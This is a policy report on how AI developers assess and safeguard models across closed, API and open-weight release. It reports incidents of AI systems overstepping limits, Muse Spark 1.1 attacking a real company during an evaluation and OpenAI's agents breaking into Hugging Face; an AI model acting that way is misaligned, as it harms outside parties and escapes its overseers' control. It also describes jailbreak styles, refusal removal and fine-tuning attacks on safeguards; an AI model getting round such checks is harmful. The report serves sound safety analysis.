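Meta relied heavily on refusal tests to show that its safeguards worked. One of these tests, SecureBio's BioTIER, consists of biology questions written by experts. Meta used the first version, which had 501 questions in three categories of dangerous knowledge. Meta AI refused 98.0 per cent of them, or all but about ten.

| Share of dangerous questions refused | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
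|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, asked directly | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.7% | 61.5% |
| BioTIER, lowest result under a fixed attack | 92.6% | 94.1% | 76.0% | 56.4% |
| Practical virology | 86.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 99.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |

The comparison somewhat favours Meta because it tested its own assistant with every safeguard in place, but tested the other companies' models through APIs, without any extra protections their apps might add. When asked directly, Meta AI did worst in practical virology, where it failed to refuse about one in eight of the questions experts thought it should refuse.

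Meta also tried five fixed attacks on BioTIER, each using the same template every time. One hid the request in text that looked like an encyclopedia article, and another used poetry. Two more added strings of characters that came from other researchers' methods and had worked on different models. A real attacker can read a refusal and try something else, and Meta planned to look into such adaptive attacks on its biological and chemical safeguards later.

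This gap is important because Meta assumes in version 2 of its framework that attackers may use automated jailbreaks against a closed deployment. On a broader test of forbidden content, an AI attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. That test used the model without Meta AI's extra safeguards and wasn't specific to weapons, but it suggests that results from fixed attacks could be too optimistic. Human testers from outside Meta also found a handful of working jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed in the assistant before launch.

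The approval was for a narrow deployment, which Meta describes as a first-party release "without an API", so the report's conclusion doesn't cover the private preview that The Decoder reported. Meta notes that some of the model's biological skills matter most when users can connect it to scientific software, for instance through an API. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons, and didn't test what would happen if someone retrained the model maliciously.

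Within those limits, Meta gave a fairly clear argument for release. It judged cyber and loss-of-control risks low enough without safeguards. For weapons, it argued that refusals, measures against persistent misuse and long-term monitoring reduced the risk from high to moderate or lower. Meta had also turned on the weapons safeguards during earlier trials with a small percentage of users. It withheld many details of its monitoring to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but outsiders can therefore judge the refusals much better than the rest of the system.

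Meta reused the argument in June for Muse Spark Contemplating. Meta reports that the model refused 95.4 per cent of BioTIER questions, so it failed to refuse about 23, up from ten. Meta still considered the existing safeguards adequate.

### What the 40 per cent minimum permits

Version 2 includes example acceptance criteria for the safeguards on a model above the "moderate or lower" threshold. Meta's criteria include at least 80 per cent refusals or safe responses on BioTIER, and at least 40 per cent against all attacks in a typical collection. The 40 per cent minimum probably applies to each attack separately, because Meta reports a separate result for each one.

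On the 501-question version, a system could therefore give unsafe answers to 100 questions when users ask directly, and to 300 when they use a known attack. Different attacks could also work on different questions. If one attack fails only on the first 40 per cent of the questions and another fails only on the last 40 per cent, an attacker who tries both can get an unsafe answer to every question.

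An attacker can also repeat a request. Suppose someone needs answers to five questions and tries each one up to three times. For this case, the table compares Meta's minimum with Meta AI's lowest result under a fixed attack, assuming that each attempt is independent.

| Outcome | At Meta's minimum | At Meta AI's lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer on one attempt | 60% | 7.4% |
| At least one unsafe answer in three attempts | 94% | 21% |
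| Unsafe answers to all five questions | 72% | 0.04% |

Attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. Repeating the question would therefore work less often than calculated, but the attacker could reword it or change the attack. The calculation also leaves out monitoring, which might detect someone who keeps asking about weapons.

On this evidence alone, a system that only just meets the minimum can't have a "moderate or lower" residual risk, which Meta defines as being unable to contribute substantially to an attack. If a model was rated high risk because of its knowledge, and a published trick still unlocked 60 per cent of the dangerous answers, much of the original risk would remain. Meta would need very good evidence that its other safeguards stopped attackers before they could use those answers.

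Meta calls the figures an "illustrative example" and may raise them for more capable models or riskier deployments. It also requires reliable refusals on tests that cover the relevant threats, plus strong evidence that safeguards can resist attacks. The 40 per cent figure is therefore only part of Meta's standard, though it is the part that outsiders can check most easily. An unsafe answer on BioTIER may be incomplete or wrong, and many of the questions concern research with legitimate uses.

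Muse Spark earned its rating with results well above the minimum. All four systems in Meta's comparison stayed above the 40 per cent minimum under every fixed attack, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the fewest questions, so that limit does little to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. The 80 per cent limit is more useful, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed it.

SecureBio has a stricter view of how models should behave. Its newer version of BioTIER has 542 questions. It thinks models should refuse 249 of them, which concern the most dangerous knowledge, for everyone, and another 149, about research that verified scientists may need, for the general public. The remaining 144 are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much. Almost all of the 52 models tested answered nearly every harmless question, and the ones they wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous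 topics. Meta could therefore probably require more refusals without making its models useless to biology students.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force until February 2026, used a qualitative standard rather than a percentage for models that needed its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. Anthropic had to show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. An attack that worked on 60 per cent of truly dangerous questions would be hard to reconcile with that standard. The standard's weakness is that Anthropic had to judge what counted as "highly unlikely", whereas anyone with the test results can check Meta's percentages.

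It would be best to combine a much higher minimum for fixed attacks with a separate test by people who adapt to the model's answers. It is unclear whether the newer framework that Meta applied to Muse Wonder keeps the BioTIER figures.

### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights on a secure server doesn't prevent others from copying some of what the model can do. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher many questions, throws away the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn from that too.

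Stanford researchers trained Alpaca by distillation, using one of OpenAI's closed models as the teacher. The teacher generated 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, but Alpaca didn't acquire all of the teacher's knowledge. The student also needs to start from a good model, so distillation makes catching up cheaper but doesn't fully replace training.

Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as a possible safeguard, because a specialised student model could learn medical diagnosis without learning what it would need to help with biological weapons. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

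In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could produce as many, so a limit on each account would do little, and the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a committee of the US Congress.

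The companies' evidence comes mostly from private logs, so outsiders can't easily check who controlled the accounts. The number of messages also doesn't measure how much the student models improved. Some critics found the complaint hypocritical, since AI companies have trained their models on other people's work without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

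When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg presented developers' freedom to distil its largest model into smaller ones as a benefit of openness, and Meta's licence allowed them to use the model's answers to improve other models. His argument is a good one for distilling a model with its owner's permission, but it is a weaker defence of using false accounts to copy a closed model, because the owner has offered access on different terms.

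The safety concern is that a student can gain the teacher's skills without its safeguards. The teacher's classifiers, monitoring and bans apply only on the original server, and the student's developer decides whether to build similar protections. Refusals offer some protection, because a student can't learn from a dangerous answer that the teacher never gave. But it can learn general skills, such as programming and scientific reasoning, which are useful for both harmless and harmful work.

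SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. Distillation may shorten that lead, although its effect is hard to separate from that of independent research. Releasing a model only in an app makes mass copying slower than through an API, but it also prevents businesses from building on the model. Developers can show a summary instead of the model's full reasoning, which gives a model trained on its outputs less to learn from but also makes it harder for honest users to find the mistake in a long calculation.

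## Open release: publishing the weights

Most of a closed model's safeguards run on servers the developer controls. In an open release, other people can run the model on their own hardware, so the developer has to do its safety work before publishing the weights and expect that some people will try to undo it.

### What disappears

When users run a model on their own hardware, the developer loses its classifiers, account checks, rate limits and monitoring, and can no longer ban anyone. When Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people were using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, it closed the accounts and reported them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. The developer of an open model would probably never have discovered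 such use.

The developer also cannot recall the model. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually took it down, but copies kept circulating, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. A developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the fault will keep the old one.

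Refusal training stays in the weights, but others can remove it. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose makers have altered the weights to stop the model refusing, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). That number counts uploads, so it is weak evidence of how many people use such models or what for. Some evidence of real attacks comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose researchers found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. However, DeepSeek also offers its models through an API, so the case doesn't prove that the hackers needed the weights.

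### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for an open model, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data for one model unfiltered, and for the others they removed text on the kinds of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

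Their filter first searched every document for a list of technical terms, and about 92 per cent passed. In the strict version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, used for the last phase of training, they had a small language model recheck the suspicious documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, so the computing required is a weak reason to skip it.

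The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent on this set, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also tested 1,076 questions in a format in which the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

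The researchers then tested whether an attacker could restore the missing biology knowledge. They fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models resisted throughout. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which someone could rent for roughly $100, and the added text amounted to less than a thousandth of the original training data. The experiment is good evidence that filtering would hold up against a hobbyist, but much weaker evidence that it would hold up against a government or a rich criminal group, which could spend thousands of times more.

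*Deep Ignorance* also includes several failures:

- A filtered model can use dangerous information that somebody puts in front of it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well.
- A second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped with that problem. It trains a model so that its internal processing gets scrambled when it deals with a forbidden subject. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.
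- The researchers tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to mislead attackers further. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the fake documents still taught them the vocabulary.

O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the right text can also read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply for an expert, but a beginner may need the model to explain the text. Muse Spark Open also has over a hundred times as many weights as their models, so the results may not carry over to a model of that size. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

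### Filtered models on the market

In autumn 2026, several Chinese developers applied the same idea to hacking. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion weights. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has verified the figures independently.

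A drop of 9.5 points is modest. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so attackers who download it gain something. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The comparison also doesn't measure how quickly someone could train the lost skill back in, which is the most important question for an open release.

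Tencent limited the cybersecurity training data for its open model Hy4 to defensive content. It filtered out exploit development, penetration testing and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Xiaojian Li, who founded the security company Fangcun AI, considers such filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness, Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports.

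Filtering also hinders defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used open models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. A model filtered like Hy4 might have been little use for this work. Filtering restricts all users equally, unlike the vetting schemes for closed models.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way round this for closed models. The developer could filter the model and keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can consult. This could also work with published weights, as long as the database stays on a guarded server. It would use the weakness they found, that a filtered model can still reason about text it receives.

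### Training that resists changes

Other researchers have tried to make a finished model hard to retrain, with mostly disappointing results. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first, but it failed quickly once the model was trained further, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that fine-tuned such a model for harmless work could therefore remove the protection by accident.

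TAR (tamper-attack resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs much computing power and is delicate to use. Two other research groups had also found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and weakened the model's writing and other abilities. For now, a developer can sensibly add such training to a filtered model, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

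### Withholding parts and setting terms

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still withhold other models, training data and code. OpenAI did not release the versions of its open model gpt-oss that it had trained to be dangerous, although they would have interested researchers. Many developers keep their training data and code private, which makes it harder to build a similar model from scratch but doesn't stop anyone from fine-tuning the published one. The strictest option is to withhold the strongest model, as Alibaba did in autumn 2026 when it presented its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Meta took a milder form of this approach with Muse Glimmer, a small open model trained on the output of a larger one.

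Licences can forbid dangerous uses, and they have some effect on companies with a reputation and assets to lose. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive. But enforcement is weak, and a licence won't deter someone who already plans to commit a serious crime. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited it.

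Finally, a developer can compare its model with those already available and publish the weights only if doing so adds little danger. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the best-documented example.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

On 5 August 2025, after a delay for extra safety testing, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's staff wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the larger model, so they trained it to be as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning".

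For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model web access, and rewarded it for doing the tasks well. For cybersecurity, they had it work as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, the hacking puzzles that Meta also uses. They used OpenAI's own training software, which is better than what most attackers would have.

OpenAI first tested whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. The model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High in both areas. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

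The second question was whether the release would help people with biology much more than the models they could already download. OpenAI ran its biology tests on other open models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concede that gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' biology capabilities, but they found no substantial advance. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

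OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check the method. They saw a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The review probably improved the tests, but the outside reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI made the decision itself.

Özcan and colleagues criticise the decision on those grounds. They argue that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a baseline that keeps changing, used its own framework and had no external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Such testing evidently didn't become a norm straight away.

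Another weakness in the comparison is that OpenAI's model card asks whether gpt-oss advanced the open frontier in biology, but not whether it did so in hacking. Later scores from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggest that it might have. DeepSeek had released R1-0528 about two months before gpt-oss, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking about three months after it.

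| Cybersecurity test | DeepSeek R1-0528 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 36.0 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | 35.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |

Two tests of unmodified models are inconclusive, and they don't refute OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold. But they show that a claim of "no substantial advance" can be true in one field but doubtful in another.

The comparison also focuses mainly on skill, but an equally skilled model can add risk if it is easier to use. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, a far larger model, had less than 5 per cent as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had at the same point.

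### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. If a search engine gives the same instructions as a model, for example, withholding the model protects nobody. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues centred their analysis on this risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims open models are dangerous to name the threat, establish how serious it is without those models and how well existing defences work, and then estimate how much risk the models add. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

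This is a sound way to judge a single release. It becomes a problem when every developer compares its model with the latest one. Suppose the best model that anyone can download gives a certain kind of attacker a 1 per cent chance of success. Each developer may raise that chance by up to a tenth, because so small a difference seems negligible. After *n* releases, the chance is:

1% × 1.1^*n*

That is 2.6 per cent after 10 releases and 6.7 per cent after 20. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model added almost nothing. If each release had been compared with the original 1 per cent, the second would have exceeded the limit.

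Tests would be unlikely to detect these steps, because reliably detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent would take about 160,000 participants in each group, and real uplift studies are far smaller. So even if a study finds "no significant difference" from the previous model, there could still be a slow but steady increase.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a developer is responsible only for the difference it makes. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, refusing to publish a similar one won't remove it. But each newly published model becomes the baseline the next developer uses to judge its own release. How much that matters depends on whether later developers would have published anyway.

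Advocates of open release can also reply that the danger of a given skill changes over time. Once browser makers have fixed the flaws that a model can find, the model is less useful to attackers, and a limit set years earlier might be needlessly strict. This argument is stronger for software than for biology, where new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take much longer.

The best reply to the step-by-step objection is to combine the comparison with a fixed limit. OpenAI did this when it tested gpt-oss against its High threshold as well as against other open models, so the objection applies only to the second test. Meta's framework also has a partly fixed baseline. It counts a catastrophe only if nobody could cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so earlier AI models don't raise the bar. However, both companies can rewrite their limits, as Meta did in April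 2026.

DeepSeek combined the two approaches in December 2026. The table follows TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and a fuller account in the business magazine Inc. Russia.

| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Further analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee; possibly a staged release |
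| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

DeepSeek rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a mediocre model that is dangerous in one area can still be placed in the top risk level. When it considers publishing a model's weights, it also tests the model without the filters used on its own service. Approval for the website or API doesn't cover the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

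The red lines improve on pure comparison, but they seem to apply mainly at L3. If a careless competitor published a model beyond those lines, DeepSeek could apparently place a slightly weaker model of its own in L1, where the conditions are lightest. DeepSeek could prevent this by applying the red lines at every level.

### How far open models trail closed ones

DeepSeek's middle level covers the gap between the best open and closed models, which has been shrinking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them on hacking and found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

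These figures come from 70 tests of separate skills. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap between open-weight models and the leading American models on long cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the newest closed models.

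The evidence is thinner for biology and general ability, though SecureBio's estimate of about four months is similar. No single figure describes the gap well, because it varies a lot. As recently as 2024, Epoch AI found gaps of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Chinese developers' new filters may also widen the gap in hacking but not elsewhere.

Defenders have roughly four to seven months between first seeing an ability in a closed model and facing it in an open model, which nobody can switch off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

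### The case for openness

On 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay defending open models. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and wanted the US government to remove the obstacles that put American ones at a disadvantage, such as limits on access to training data.

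Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in this. Nolan suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'. Two months later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its flagship, Muse Wonder, closed, so it doesn't act as though every model should be open. But the argument has support from companies with different interests. In July, more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

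One benefit of publishing the weights is price competition. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with enough servers can host an open model, so hosts compete until the price approaches the cost of computing. With a closed model, the developer decides who may sell access and largely sets the price.

Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers inspect a model. O'Brien and colleagues needed full access to the weights to find out that circuit breaking collapses after ordinary fine-tuning. A researcher with only API access might have seen the model refuse requests and concluded that it was safe. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could continue the work.

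Running a model locally lets a hospital keep patients' records on its own computers. It also protects users from losing access because of decisions made elsewhere. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Anthropic had to suspend both models for everyone. A company running a downloaded model could have kept using it.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if American companies don't release open models, they give up the chance to make safer models the standard. Developers around the world will use whichever open models are good, and in September most of the capable ones were Chinese. This argument is more persuasive than an appeal to national pride, but it depends on the American models having safeguards that survive publication, and so far only filtering has shown much promise.

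### The case for conditions

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out the classic case for restraint in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open software had done a great deal of good, and thought that most AI models could safely be open too. But they worried that a few highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They suggested that developers could pursue many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers special access, releasing a model in stages, or letting the public take part in decisions about it.

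The proposal for special access and staged release meets the needs of some defenders of openness better than others. Special access can satisfy a researcher who wants to inspect a model, and a staged release gives people time to discover problems before the weights are published. Neither does much for a hospital that wants independence from its supplier, or for a competitor that wants to offer the model more cheaply.

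In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues focus on the lack of common standards, which means one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal testing. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They have since suggested that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, but the LLaMA and miqu leaks show that weights shared with a limited group can still become public.

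They also warn against taking comfort from the absence of a catastrophe so far. Past open models may have been harmless because they weren't very capable, so their record is weak evidence about the next ones. The case for a ban calls for caution too, because nobody has shown that an open model has already made a biological attack possible. A ban would have definite drawbacks, while the harm it is meant to prevent is uncertain.

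The Manhattan Institute favours competition but takes a similar position. It proposes exempting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule could create pressure to pass models, so the evaluator would need the power to delay a release.

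Governments can also try to control publication directly. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of models the ministry considers "world-leading". Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls help only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public.

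The Chinese companies' recent caution weakens the popular argument that developers should publish everything because Chinese competitors will do so anyway. By December, Alibaba had held back a flagship model, Moonshot and Tencent had filtered their models, and DeepSeek had set conditions for future releases. They may have acted partly to prepare for the export rules, and they could change course. Still, an American developer that withholds a dangerous model can no longer assume that a Chinese company will soon release a comparable one.

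The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a dangerous skill helps defenders as much as attackers. In cybersecurity it often does, since a company can use an open model to find a flaw in its own software and fix it the same week. In biology, a model that helps someone design a virus may also help vaccine researchers, but they need months to respond, so a developer should demand much stronger evidence before publishing a model with that skill.

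## Moving a model from one tier to another

A developer assesses one version of a model, with certain tools and for certain users. If the developer later offers the model to more people or gives users more control, the assessment may no longer apply. DeepSeek partly addresses this by requiring separate approval to publish weights, but smaller changes can also make an assessment out of date.

### What makes an assessment out of date

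Access to a model can widen without a change of tier, and wider access is the most obvious reason for a new assessment. In April 2026, Meta approved the first Muse Spark for its own assistant, without an API. In July it released version 1.1 through a public API preview as well. Both were closed releases, but API customers could do more with the model than users of the assistant could. Meta published a new evaluation report for version 1.1, which was necessary because the April approval didn't cover API use.

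New software around a model can also change what it can do. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares ordinary Muse Spark with the version that coordinates several agents. The newer version scored about 2 to 5 points higher on three of four biology tests and about 2 points lower on the fourth. Meta had to run the tests to find out that the differences were small and the rating stayed the same.

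A model can become more capable while its name hardly changes. In April, Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower for cyberattacks, even before safeguards. Three months later, Meta could not rule out that version 1.1 reached the high threshold. A customer who had read only the April report would not have known about that possibility.

Incidents can reveal problems that the tests missed. Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a security firm's evaluation in August, about a month after Meta published its report on the model. Meta would need to know whether the model had ignored its instructions or the testers had accidentally left it a way out of the test environment. The first may call for a new loss-of-control assessment, while the second mainly requires fixing the test environment.

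A model can become riskier without changing if someone discovers a jailbreak, writes better software for agents or finds a cheaper way to fine-tune it. Meta allows for this in version 2 of its framework by reserving the right to re-evaluate safeguards periodically. It can then improve the safeguards on a closed model, but if the weights are public, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

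### Meta's rules for changes

Version 2 distinguishes changes that need a new preparedness report from changes that need an update to an existing one. Minor modifications need neither.

| Change | What Meta promises |
|---|---|
| Meta releases a frontier model that it trained from scratch | New report |
| An update uses substantially more computing, or the model crosses a risk threshold | New report |
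| New tools, surrounding software or types of input make a released model materially more capable in a dangerous area | New report |
| Users get more control, for example when a closed model becomes open | Prompt update |
| A major incident changes Meta's view of the risk | Prompt update |
| Light fine-tuning or a small added tool slightly increases dangerous capabilities | No new report; the model keeps its rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards |

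Without the exemption for minor modifications, Meta might have to repeat months of testing after teaching a model to format spreadsheets. But Meta has to know that a change is minor before using the exemption, and sometimes it can only find out by testing. In the earlier example with hacking puzzles, fine-tuning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from only 10 to 15 per cent, yet this was enough to cross Meta's cut-off. A sensible minimum would be to rerun the automated tests after every modification and repeat the more expensive human studies only if the scores change.

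Small changes can also add up. Meta handles this well for computing, because it compares each update with the last version that had a published report. If that version took 100 units of computing in total and three updates each raised the total by 15 per cent, Meta would compare the final total of 152 with the original 100. But Version 2 doesn't define a "substantial" increase, and it sets no such baseline for capabilities. Several tools that each seem minor could together make a model much more dangerous, so Meta should compare capabilities with the last reported version too.

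Meta's promise to update a report "promptly" doesn't require it to publish the update before moving a model to another tier. Meta does have to assess the remaining risk before deployment, so its executives should have the evidence in time, but the public may get it later. The delay is tolerable when Meta opens an API, because it can still respond to criticism by restricting access, whereas after an open release criticism can influence only the next model.

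These rules come from version 2, and it is unclear whether the framework Meta used in October keeps them.

### Why open release should come last

As long as a developer keeps the only copies of the weights, it can reverse any change of tier by ending a trial, removing a partner or closing an API, although it can't undo what people have already done with the model's answers. An open release can't be reversed, so it makes sense to use a reversible tier first, even for a model that the developer intends to publish.

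Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a serious flaw nobody has found, and that three months of closed use would reveal such a flaw 60 per cent of the time. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, it runs a 5 per cent risk of publishing a flawed model. If it waits three months and finds nothing, the remaining risk is:

0.05 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 2.1%

Waiting helps less if some flaws appear only after retraining, because users of a closed model can't alter its weights. If half of all serious flaws are of this kind, closed use would reveal only 30 per cent of all serious flaws, and the remaining risk would be about 3.6 per cent. To find the flaws that appear only after retraining, the developer has to retrain the model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

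The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a period without incidents as a closed model is useful but insufficient evidence. It is useful only if the developer would cancel the open release after finding a problem. Delay also means that researchers who need the weights and hospitals that can't send data to an outside server have to wait. For a model that couldn't contribute much to a catastrophe even after retraining, the harm from waiting may be greater than the benefit.

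### The Muse models in 2026

Meta's releases in 2026 mostly followed this order. The table gives the rating for chemical and biological weapons, the area where Meta rated the first Muse Spark high.

| Date | Model | Tier | Chemical and biological rating before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed | High |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | High not ruled out |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Moderate or lower |
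| October | Muse Wonder | Closed | High not ruled out |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Not given in the announcement |

The April assessment gives a good reason for keeping the first Muse Spark closed. Meta had reduced the weapons risk to moderate or lower partly through long-term monitoring and measures against persistent misuse, which work only on its own systems. If it had published the weights, it would have lost these protections and needed a new argument that the model was safe.

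Muse Glimmer was an easier model to publish. It has 30 billion weights, and Meta derived it from Muse Spark, according to TechCentral.ie. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model moderate or lower for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, but marks the last two ratings as "inferred". The inference seems reasonable if Meta based it on the first Muse Spark, which had the same ratings, because a much smaller model trained on its output would probably be less capable. The inference would be weaker if Meta had started from version 1.1, which had a higher cyber risk.

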